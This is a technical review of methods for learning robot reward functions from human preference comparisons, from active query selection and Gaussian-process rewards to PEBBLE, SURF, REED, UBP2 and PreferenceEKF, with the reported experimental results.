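### Knowing when to stop

The algorithm can also use information gain to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost, on the same scale as the gain, for the time or effort it takes to answer. The algorithm stops once no available query's gain exceeds its cost. They proved that this rule is optimal, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a series of queries fixed in advance. A query whose gain doesn't exceed its cost may still be worth asking if its answer shows which question to ask next, so the algorithm can stop too early.

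The theoretical guarantee for greedy selection has a similar gap. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues stated that greedy queries would gather nearly as much information as the best possible series if somewhat more of them were asked. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık says that information gain has no such guarantee. The usual proof requires that a query never becomes more informative as other answers come in. In the example, however, comparing cells 1 and 2 would yield 0.41 bit at the start and 0.53 bit once the owner has chosen cell 2 over cell 3. The case for information gain therefore rests mostly on experiments. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it covers only the volume removed, and a query with two identical behaviours removes as much volume as any other.

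### Tests with simulated users and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. For each task, they drew 100 true rewards at random and generated 500,000 possible queries from random actions. They measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. The algorithm learned significantly faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random queries.

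Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because two identical behaviours then no longer get the best score. Information gain was still faster.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 did so for a real robot arm. Each person got 15 queries from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. After the two simulated tasks, they saw the behaviour each learned reward produced, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. The study didn't test random queries, so it shows an advantage over volume removal but not how many queries active selection saves.

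A person can also save queries by demonstrating the task once at the start. Bıyık tested this with simulated users and volume removal. One demonstration and 10 queries gave the same alignment as 30 queries alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in the reaching task. But poor demonstrations can slow the learning. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations were difficult to produce, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one.

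### Batch selection

Choosing each query separately can leave people waiting. In a study that Bıyık describes, 15 people taught a robot arm with one demonstration and 15 queries. Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations, the average time per query ranged from 79 seconds for driving to 189 seconds for a swimming robot.

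To save time, the algorithm can choose a batch of queries at once. It then updates its posterior only once per batch, and several people can answer at the same time if they have the same preferences. But the algorithm can't use the answer to one query to choose another in the same batch.

In the four-goal example, suppose the robot may ask two questions, each comparing neighbouring cells. If it asks them one at a time, it first compares cells 2 and 3. Depending on the answer, it then compares either cells 1 and 2 or cells 3 and 4, and it gains 1.06 bits in total. If it has to choose both questions in advance, it gains at most 0.85 bits, by comparing cells 2 and 3 in one question and cells 1 and 2 in the other.

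Taking the queries with the highest individual scores is even worse. The comparison of cells 2 and 3 has the highest score, so the robot would ask it twice, for a total of 0.74 bit. In a large pool, the highest-scoring queries tend to be near-copies of each other. A good batch therefore needs queries that are both informative and different from each other.

Bıyık and Sadigh tried several ways of spreading out a batch. One sorts the 200 highest-scoring queries into ten clusters and takes the central query from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and discards the one with the lower score until ten are left. In tests with error-prone simulated users on an abstract control problem, successive elimination did best on average among the batch methods. All the batch methods needed fewer queries than random selection to reach the same alignment, but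 more than choosing queries one at a time. The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It is based on the assumption that only the best query in each batch removes any volume, so it allows batches of ten to need ten times as many queries as choosing them one at a time.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced volume removal with information gain in these methods and added a more principled way to combine gain and variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, two queries with information gains g₁ and g₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1 get the joint score

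g₁² g₂² (1 − s²).

Two queries worth 0.53 bit each, with a similarity of 0.95, have a joint score of 0.008. Replacing one of them with a query worth 0.41 bit that has a similarity of only 0.2 to the other raises the score to 0.045. The algorithm builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the one that raises the joint score most.

The tests covered five simulated tasks, with 100 random true reward functions for each task and queries in batches of ten. The simulated users answered 60 queries, or 90 in the lunar landing task, which has more features. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination was fastest in lunar landing. The simulated users never made mistakes, and choosing queries helps less when answers are noisy, so the results probably overstate how well the methods would do with people.

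Generating a query took about 3 seconds on average with the batch methods, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when the algorithm composed queries one at a time. The batch methods were faster partly because they chose queries from a ready-made pool, while the slower method searched through all possible movements. That search sometimes failed, which is why the slower method learned less per query in the tossing and lunar landing tasks. Biyik and colleagues expect that choosing single queries from the same pool would give better results per query than batches but take too long.

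Bıyık and Sadigh also tested successive elimination, with volume removal as the score, on ten people, who each answered 150 queries about a driving task and 150 about a tossing task. Each task had four features, which for the car were lane position, speed, heading and distance to another car. The car drove sensibly after about 70 queries, and the tossing robot settled on a throw after about 100. By comparison, if every answer were perfect and halved the space of possible weights, about 27 answers would be enough to learn each of the four weights to within 1%. Most people wanted similar driving, but two were more tolerant of collisions or near misses. In the tossing task, some people preferred the near basket and others the far one, and the learned weights reflected these preferences.

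### Gaussian-process rewards

A reward that is linear in its features can't express a preference for a middle value of a feature. If the only feature is speed, a positive weight makes the fastest movement best and a negative weight makes the slowest best. A designer can add a feature such as how far the speed is from 5 metres per second, but only if they already know that 5 is the right speed.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by modelling the reward with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The model gives each behaviour an expected reward and a variance, and it assumes that behaviours with similar features have similar rewards. If the person likes a behaviour at 5 metres per second, the expected reward also rises at 4.9 and 5.1, but it hardly changes at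 9. The reward can therefore have any reasonably smooth shape.

After a preference answer, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. Bıyık and colleagues replace it with a close substitute, a Gaussian centred on the most probable rewards, whose spread matches the curvature of the posterior at that point. This makes it possible to calculate information gain with a formula, without drawing many samples of the whole function. The calculation uses the expected rewards of the two behaviours and the variance of the gap between them:

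variance of the gap = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Similar behaviours have a high covariance, Cov(A, B), because their rewards rise and fall together. If the two behaviours are identical, the variance of the gap between their rewards is zero, and so is the information gain. Suppose A and B have the same expected reward. If the standard deviation of the gap is three times that of the noise in the person's judgement, the answer provides about two-thirds of a bit of information. If it is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the answer provides less than 0.01 bit.

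The study compared three methods: a Gaussian process with active queries, a Gaussian process with random queries, and a linear reward with active queries. Ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person had privately assigned different scores to the targets. The robot had no data on the targets' locations and learned the reward from two features, the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 queries for each method, and five random queries to test the predictions.

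| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, active queries | 62% | 3.4 |

Active queries improved the Gaussian process's accuracy by 12 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, but with ten people and five test queries each, it amounts to about six answers out of 50. The ratings suggest that the form of the reward mattered at least as much as the choice of queries. The linear reward could only favour extreme speeds and angles, so it usually missed targets in the middle. Its shots got lower ratings than those of the Gaussian process with random queries.

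In simulations with the same kinds of driving and tossing tasks as before, active queries also clearly beat random ones. Most random actions lead to dull behaviour, such as a car shuffling back and forth or a robot never hitting the object it is supposed to toss. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested the learned rewards on a deliberately varied set of behaviours. They warn that on a large test set full of dull behaviours, random queries can appear to do as well as active ones or better, because the random training queries are full of the same dull behaviours. A reported advantage over random queries thus depends partly on which behaviours the experimenter considers important.

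### What the successes depend on

All of these experiments involved few unknowns. The driving and tossing tasks had two to four features, and lunar landing had six. With so few weights, a thousand samples can represent the posterior reasonably well. Gaussian processes don't have a fixed set of weights, but they still need few features because the calculations slow down as features are added. Bıyık and colleagues chose Gaussian processes over neural networks because they expected the larger number of parameters in a neural network to make active selection impractical or remove its benefit.

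The designers also supplied the features. In the tossing task, they gave the learner the distance to the nearest basket, so it only had to learn how much that distance mattered, not discover its relevance from the robot's joint positions. Much of the knowledge needed for the task was therefore in place before the first query, and the query count doesn't include the work of supplying it. The Gaussian process reduced this work by cutting the features the tossing robot needed from four to two. But someone still had to choose the two, because a complete record of the robot's movements would have had far too many dimensions. Omitting a feature is a more serious problem than weighting one badly. If the person cares about noise and no feature measures it, no choice of queries can teach the robot to be quiet.

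Finally, the pool has to contain informative queries. Biyik and colleagues point out that comparing two failures can reveal the weights, so the pool has to cover the range of the features well but doesn't have to include successful behaviour. In their short simulated tasks, 500,000 pairs generated from random actions gave enough coverage. In longer tasks, random actions may never produce some important differences, and careful selection can't make up for that. Composing new behaviours for each query avoids this limit in principle, but the search becomes harder with every additional time step and joint. Biyik and colleagues had to shorten their tasks to make that search feasible, and for the robot arm it was still too slow to include in the comparison.

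## What can an agent learn without asking a person?

An agent can learn from its own experience which situations it can reach and what its actions lead to, but not what a person wants. Recording this unlabelled experience takes no human time. Researchers turned to it after replacing hand-made reward features with neural networks, which saved designers work but required more queries.

### Rewards without hand-made features

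Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the agent's raw observations instead of features chosen by a designer. For simulated robots, a small network with two layers of 64 units turned each observation and action into a reward. For Atari games, the network's input was the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels. The earlier work they built on used rewards that were linear in hand-coded features, on tasks with four degrees of freedom, while their own robot tasks had dozens.

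They also removed other clues about the task by blanking out the score on the Atari screens and letting a robot's run continue after it fell over.

With 700 labels per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success later. The Atari games were harder. Contractors answered 5,500 queries per game, and their answers often trained the agent about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Training on 3,300 simulated labels matched or nearly matched training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but simulated labels never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short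 clips of that game are confusing. Each human-label result comes from a single run.

The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer.

By comparison, Bıyık and Sadigh's tossing robot was given four features and settled on a throw after about 100 queries. The tasks are too different to show how much of the increase in queries came from the neural network. Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler reward model would have been enough for their robot tasks, because the true rewards were quadratic functions of the observations. They used the network because it could also learn rewards that weren't quadratic.

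### Exploring first and relabelling old experience

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, addressed two kinds of waste in this procedure. The first queries usually show an untrained robot moving aimlessly, so the answers give little information about the task. The reinforcement learning algorithms of 2017 also used each stretch of experience for one round of training and then discarded it.

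PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without queries, which lasts about 10,000 steps in later implementations. The agent gets an artificial reward for visiting as wide a variety of states as possible, and the algorithm measures this variety by entropy. If the grid robot divides its time evenly among 4 cells, the entropy is 2 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for all 25 cells. A robot with many joints almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the algorithm estimates entropy from distances and gives a larger reward for a state that is far from its neighbours in memory. The first queries can then show a wide range of behaviour.

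After that, PEBBLE stores every move and reuses the stored moves many times to train the policy. Each stored move includes a reward, which goes out of date as more answers come in. Suppose the grid robot's first reward model gives mud +0.5, and after ten answers it gives mud −2. Without an update, thousands of stored moves onto mud would still have a reward of +0.5, and training on them would keep teaching the robot to go there. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored move whenever the reward model changes. A few new answers can change what the agent learns from its whole history, without any new steps in the environment. In a test with a four-legged walking robot, this relabelling greatly improved the results, and exploration improved them further.

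People taught PEBBLE agents new behaviours with 50 to 200 queries. A backflip took 50, compared with 900 in a 2017 experiment, although the two experiments had no common measure of backflip quality.

The budgets were much larger on Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Lee, Smith and Abbeel used budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for most of the tasks they tried, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would take 21 to 35 hours to give 25,000 labels. The labels in these experiments came from a simulated teacher, as did those in the experiments with SURF, REED, Meta-Reward-Net and UBP2 described below.

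### Pseudo-labels and cropped segments

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two ways of getting more training data from the same answers. The first is pseudo-labelling, which uses the current reward model to predict the answer for pairs of segments that nobody has compared. The algorithm treats a prediction as a real answer only if the predicted probability that one segment is preferred is above a threshold, usually 0.99. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two segments' predicted total rewards.

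A pseudo-label contains no new information about the person. It pushes the reward model towards confident predictions on the agent's own experience, which helps if most of those predictions are right but reinforces errors when the model is confidently wrong. Performance fell when Park and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to 0.95.

The second device, temporal cropping, assumes that a person's preference would stay the same if both clips were slightly shorter or started slightly later. The algorithm cuts clips of 60 steps down to between 45 and 55 steps. The two cropped clips can start at different points, but they must have the same length because the Bradley–Terry formula compares total rewards. One answer can then label 1,441 overlapping pairs. The assumption fails if the decisive event, such as the arm grasping a handle, is in the part the algorithm cuts off.

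The algorithm also combines the two techniques by predicting a pseudo-label from the full segments and then training on the cropped ones. This teaches the reward model to make consistent predictions for slightly different clips of the same behaviour.

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six Meta-World tasks, with 400 to 10,000 labels, and on three simulated walking and running tasks, with 100 or 1,000 labels. SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward in four of the six Meta-World tasks. In one of these, opening a window, it did so with 400 labels, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. On the two-legged Walker, each device helped on its own and combining them worked best, with the largest gains at 50 and 100 labels. SURF also learned to walk from camera images with 200 labels, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

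### Rewards that build on a prediction of the next state

SURF still trains the reward model only to predict preferences. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) introduces REED, a method that also trains part of the model to predict what the agent's actions will do. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and a third combines the two into a list of numbers. From this list, a simple layer predicts the encoding of the next state. Every recorded move provides a training example, because the recording already contains the next state. A linear layer calculates the reward from the same list, and the algorithm fits this reward to the preference answers.

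The learned numbers therefore replace hand-made features. If two different joint movements both tip a robot onto its back, they should get similar encodings, so one answer about falling can affect the reward for both.

A known failure of this kind of training is that the encoder gives every state the same numbers, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but the encoding useless. The distillation version of REED only rewards a close match between the predicted and true next states, and it often failed in this way on Meta-World, where successive observations look much alike. The contrastive version must pick out the true next state from a set of others, which is impossible if they all have the same encoding, and it was more robust.

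To check whether any additional training task would help as much as REED's, Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model to give consistent results for altered versions of the same camera image. With 50 labels on Walker, this raised the score only from 5.5% to 5.6% of what an agent with the true reward achieved. REED did better than this for every number of labels tested, so learning about the consequences of actions seems to explain at least part of its gain.

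### Meta-Reward-Net

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Errors in the reward model affect the policy through this function. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, therefore adjust the reward model according to how well the resulting value function predicts the person's answers. Each adjustment has four steps:

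1. The algorithm copies the value function and trains the copy for one step, using the current reward model's scores for a batch of stored moves.
2. It uses the copy to predict the answers to past queries. The segment whose first move has the higher value should be the preferred one.
3. It works out, by the chain rule, how a small change in each reward would have changed the copy and so improved those predictions, and it adjusts the reward model accordingly.
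4. It trains the real value function and the policy with the adjusted rewards.

The answers can affect the rewards of moves that never appeared in a query. The reward model also still learns from the answers in the usual way.

The method is a two-level optimisation within one task, with the value function and policy on the inner level and the reward model on the outer level. It doesn't learn across tasks, despite the word "meta" in its name. Its prediction rule is approximate because it uses the value of a segment's first move, which includes rewards after the segment ends and assumes the agent follows its current policy. Two segments that begin alike get similar predictions even if one later goes badly.

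Liu and colleagues used 100 labels for simple tasks such as pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a door or a drawer, 4,000 for sweeping and 10,000 for hammering. Their method outperformed PEBBLE and SURF with these numbers of labels, but did worse than training on the true reward. Its advantage on Walker and door opening shrank as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000.

### How the methods compare

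The reported gains depend partly on who runs the comparison. Park and colleagues found that SURF clearly beat PEBBLE on Walker with 100 labels. Liu and colleagues ran SURF's published code, also with 100 labels, and found almost no difference between the two. Metcalf and colleagues tested all the methods together, with ten runs for each result. The table shows each method's return under the true reward as a share of the return of an agent trained on that reward, averaged over all of training.

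| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
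| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm, pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Failed | 0.49 |
| Arm, pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | Failed | 0.65 |
| Arm, sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | Failed | 0.21 |
| Arm, sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | Failed | 0.47 |

With 50 labels, the distillation version of REED does about as well on the quadruped as PEBBLE does with 500. Metcalf and colleagues describe REED's saving as an order of magnitude, but in the table this holds only for that version and that task. On Walker and Cheetah, REED with 50 labels comes fairly close to PEBBLE with 500 but doesn't match it. On the arm tasks, contrastive REED with 2,500 labels does worse than PEBBLE with 10,000, so the saving there is less than fourfold. The savings were larger with camera images, where REED beat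 PEBBLE on all the walking and running tasks with a tenth of the labels and matched it on the arm tasks with a quarter.

Most of the gains also shrink as the budget grows. Contrastive REED had the highest average in the table, 0.64, compared with 0.57 for Meta-Reward-Net, 0.55 for SURF and 0.46 for PEBBLE. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3, so small differences within a row mean little.

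These simulated teachers never made mistakes. In a wider set of tests, Metcalf and colleagues included teachers that sometimes gave wrong answers or declared ties. Contrastive REED then averaged 0.68, while SURF (0.54) and Meta-Reward-Net (0.50) did little or no better than PEBBLE (0.53). The gap may arise because SURF and Meta-Reward-Net draw further conclusions from each answer, including the wrong ones, whereas REED also learns from recorded moves, which are correct whatever the teacher answers.

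### Learned dynamics models

REED predicts the next state only to get a better encoding. A full dynamics model can chain such predictions to simulate behaviour that the agent has never carried out, as the learned driving simulator of Kazantzidis and colleagues does. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) applied this idea to robots, in a method called MoP-RL. The robot can show a person simulated movements and ask which is better, so it doesn't have to perform a risky movement to learn that the person dislikes it. It also needs far fewer steps in the real environment, both to produce queries and to improve its policy. Imperfect demonstrations can pre-train the reward model before the robot moves. However, the queries are only as accurate as the dynamics model, which MoP-RL trains in advance on data that someone has to collect.

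Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, start with no data and learn the dynamics model and the reward together. Their method, which appeared in June 2026, uses the dynamics model to decide what the robot should try next. It asks about segments that the robot has actually carried out. At each step, a planner imagines 512 sequences of actions, usually seven steps long, and refines the best ones over six rounds. The robot performs the first action of the winning plan and then plans again. The score of a plan is

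score = Σ γᵗ [r + λ₁u(reward) + λ₂u(dynamics)] + γᴴ [q + λ₃u(value)].

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan. r is the predicted reward at each step, and q is the value function's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The u terms measure how much several separately trained models disagree, and the algorithm adjusts the weights λ during training.

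Disagreement raises a plan's score, so the robot favours plans whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose a familiar push has a predicted total of 3.0 and a bonus of 0.1, for a score of 3.1, while an untried grasp has a predicted total of 2.6 and a bonus of 0.8, for a score of 3.4. The robot tries the grasp. Once it has used up its query budget, it stops planning and follows its learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks. The label budget ranged from 500 for closing a door or a window to 10,000 for hammering, with 5,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping. Averaged over a million training steps, the success rate was 76.1% for UBP2, 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net and 60.8% for RUNE, a variant of PEBBLE that explores where its reward models disagree. UBP2 without its uncertainty terms reached 62.6%. UBP2 had the highest average in nine of the ten tasks, but it led by less than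 one percentage point in sweeping and unlocking a door. The clearest gain was in opening a drawer, where it succeeded 77.7% of the time and no other method exceeded 44%. In hammering it reached only 29.9%, despite having the largest budget.

Every method had the same number of labels on a given task, so these results mainly show that UBP2 learns in fewer environment steps, not how many queries it saves. Nabail and colleagues reduced the number of labels in only two tasks, where UBP2 remained effective.

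They also removed one part of the method at a time, with five runs per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing queries | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Planning to reduce uncertainty about the reward, which the queries are meant to resolve, made almost no difference on average. In the door-opening task, the success rate was 84.5% without it and 70.7% with it. Uncertainty about the dynamics mattered more, and a robot can reduce that by acting, without asking anyone.

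The rule for choosing queries had a larger effect than any other single part, although it can favour uninformative queries. It scores each query by adding the average predicted probability that the first segment wins to the standard deviation of the models' predictions. A query scores 0.95 if all the models predict 95%, but only 0.80 if their predictions average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, even though the answer to the second query would give the reward model more information.

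In tests with camera images, Nabail and colleagues used DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, to convert each image into features. With these features, UBP2 performed better than the methods without a dynamics model on Walker but worse on Cheetah.

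## Does careful query selection still pay when the reward is a neural network?

Information gain is easy to estimate when a reward has four weights, because a thousand samples can cover the plausible combinations. Even a small neural network that computes reward from 17 measurements of a simulated running robot's state, using two hidden layers of 64 units, has 5,377 weights. A random walk would take a very long time to cover the plausible combinations of that many weights, and the algorithm would have to repeat the walk after every answer.

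The plausible weight settings also form many separate clusters, partly because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the reward function unchanged. Even if the posterior is simplified to a single bell-shaped cluster, the algorithm has to record how each weight varies with every other. That takes a table of about 29 million numbers for 5,377 weights, and a trillion numbers for a million weights.

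### Approximations to the posterior

Researchers therefore replace the posterior with something that takes less compute. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces a new method and compares it with four common substitutes.

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same answers. They start from different random weights and process the answers in different orders, so they learn different reward functions. The algorithm treats each reward function as a posterior sample. An ensemble can reach several clusters, but each extra sample requires training another network, so most ensembles have only about five members.

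Dropout requires only one network. At each training step, the algorithm switches off a random part of it, 30% in Zhou and Biyik's tests. To get samples, it runs the trained network repeatedly with different parts switched off. This takes little compute, but earlier researchers found that the samples approximate the posterior poorly.

A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It gives a wide spread to directions in which the loss barely rises, because the answers hardly constrain them. The result is a Gaussian around a single solution, similar to the Gaussian Bıyık and colleagues used for Gaussian-process rewards. The last substitute draws proper random-walk samples, but only for the network's final layer (65 weights in the example), and keeps the other layers fixed.

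### Ensemble disagreement

The simplest way to choose a query with an ensemble is to find a pair of segments on which the networks disagree. The algorithm draws many pairs at random, and each network predicts which segment the person will prefer. The algorithm then asks the person about the pair for which the predictions vary most. If a fraction p of the networks predict that the person will prefer segment A, the variance of the predictions is p(1 − p), which is highest when the networks are evenly split.

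This score ignores how large the predicted differences are. Suppose that in an ensemble of seven networks, four put A ahead by 0.05 for one pair and three put B ahead by 0.05. For another pair, five put A ahead by 3 and two put B ahead by 3. The first pair scores higher, 0.245 compared with 0.204. But the answer for that pair would be close to a coin flip whichever network is right, so it provides about 0.0004 bit of information, while the answer for the second provides about 0.61 bit. Seven networks can also produce only four different scores, so in a large pool many pairs tie for the highest score.

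Measuring the variance of the predicted probabilities, instead of the votes, solves the problem in this example. The scores become 0.00015 and 0.17. But networks can still disagree for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a random resample of the answers, which leaves out about 37% of them. If the person has no preference about some kind of pair, their answers to such pairs are arbitrary. Networks that fit different arbitrary answers then disagree, and the algorithm selects more of these pairs. Random starting weights can similarly make networks disagree about strange segments, such as a robot twitching on its back, where no earlier answer constrains the predictions.

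### Mixed results from 2017 to 2023

Christiano and colleagues chose queries by disagreement but called this a crude approximation. When they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that choosing queries this way made performance worse in some tasks. They thought it would be better to choose queries by the expected value of the answer, but left that for later work.

Disagreement did better in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. The benchmark covers uniform random sampling, disagreement, entropy (which favours pairs for which a single reward model's prediction is closest to 50%), and combinations that shortlist uncertain pairs and then keep a varied subset. Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement in all their experiments because it led to the best policies more reliably than the benchmark's other methods. Their comparison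 of REED with PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net therefore already includes the benefit of selecting queries by disagreement.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied agents that learn entirely from recordings, without taking new steps in the environment. The algorithm picks its queries from a fixed dataset, fits a reward model to the answers, and trains a policy with offline reinforcement learning. The recordings came from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for this kind of learning.

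Shin and colleagues first checked whether these datasets were suitable for testing reward models, and many weren't. For one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy trained with the same reward for every move scored 1,193, while one trained with the true reward scored 1,152. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can produce a good policy whatever the reward. They therefore concentrated on five tasks in which uninformative rewards clearly reduced performance. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is that of a policy trained on the true reward.

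| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running robot | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |
| Average | 87 | 98 | 102 | 72 | 69 |

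Shin and colleagues concluded that ensemble disagreement beat random queries in all five tasks, but their results show it doing worse in merging traffic. Information gain has the highest average only because of the kitchen task. In the other four tasks it averaged 88, about the same as random queries. With dropout, selected queries usually did worse than random ones. Each score is an average of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

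The ranking also depended on the algorithm used to train the policy. With a different offline algorithm, the score for ensemble disagreement in the small maze fell from 94 to 55, while the score for random queries rose from 78 to 87.

Query selection had a more consistent effect on the accuracy of the reward model. After ten rounds of queries, reward models trained on queries chosen by disagreement predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on random queries in all six tasks tested. In the medium maze, for example, accuracy was 78% with disagreement and 69% with random queries. In merging traffic, disagreement produced a more accurate reward model (88% compared with 84%) but a worse policy.

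### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF (September 2026) makes the posterior manageable by restricting it to a small part of the network's weight space. Earlier research had shown that a network can often learn a task even when training can change its weights along only a limited number of directions.

The algorithm first trains a network on eight labelled pairs and keeps 200 snapshots of its weights along the way. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in which the weights moved most. From this point, the algorithm describes every candidate network by 200 numbers, z, which give the distance to move along each direction from the final snapshot:

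weights = final snapshot + A z,

where the columns of the matrix A are the directions. The covariance table for z has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million. Random directions also work, and they can match or beat the learned ones when there are enough of them. They also make the eight initial labels unnecessary.

To update z, the algorithm uses an extended Kalman filter, a relative of the methods that engineers use to track an object from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of z and a measure of its uncertainty, and corrects both after each answer. If z were a single number with variance v, the correction would be

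gain = s v / (s² v + n),

new z = z + gain × (answer − predicted probability of A),

new v = v − gain × s × v.

The answer is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity s is how much the predicted probability changes when z changes slightly, and n is an allowance for noise, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07.

Suppose the estimate of z is 0, its variance is 1, and the reward gap between A and B is 2z. The predicted probability of A is 0.5 and s is 0.5, so the gain is about 1.56. If the person chooses A, the estimate rises to 0.78, the variance falls to 0.22, and the predicted probability of A rises to 0.83. If the algorithm had already predicted A with 95% probability, the same answer would have raised the estimate by only 0.06. The formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line near the current estimate, so the algorithm repeats the correction several times, recomputing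 the line at each new estimate.

To choose the next query, the algorithm draws 100 samples of z, turns each one into a complete network, and estimates the information gain of the pairs in a pool of 150,000. It doesn't retrain on earlier answers, because the estimate and its covariance already summarise them. Training took about 12 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for last-layer sampling. Much of the difference is because the other two methods retrained on all the answers after each query.

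Zhou and Biyik tested the five methods on 12 D4RL datasets, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each method got 60 queries after the initial eight and was run 12 times per task. The simulated teacher answered roughly 5–15% of the queries incorrectly. The score was the log-likelihood of held-out answers, averaged over the course of learning. A higher score means the reward model assigned those answers a higher probability.

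| Method | Gain from choosing queries instead of drawing them at random | Statistically significant? | PreferenceEKF's lead when both methods choose queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | No | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | Yes | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | No | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | Yes | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF made the best predictions overall, although its lead over last-layer sampling wasn't statistically significant. It gained almost nothing from choosing its queries. By these figures, PreferenceEKF with random queries would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones, so the better posterior improved predictions more than query selection did. PreferenceEKF already had part of its lead before the first query, perhaps because the other methods had overfitted the eight initial answers.

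A better posterior doesn't always mean a larger benefit from query selection. Dropout and Laplace, which had by far the worst predictions, gained little or nothing, probably because their uncertainty estimates were misleading. The two best methods also gained little, perhaps because they could already learn most of what they needed from random queries. The ensemble, whose predictions fell in between, gained the most.

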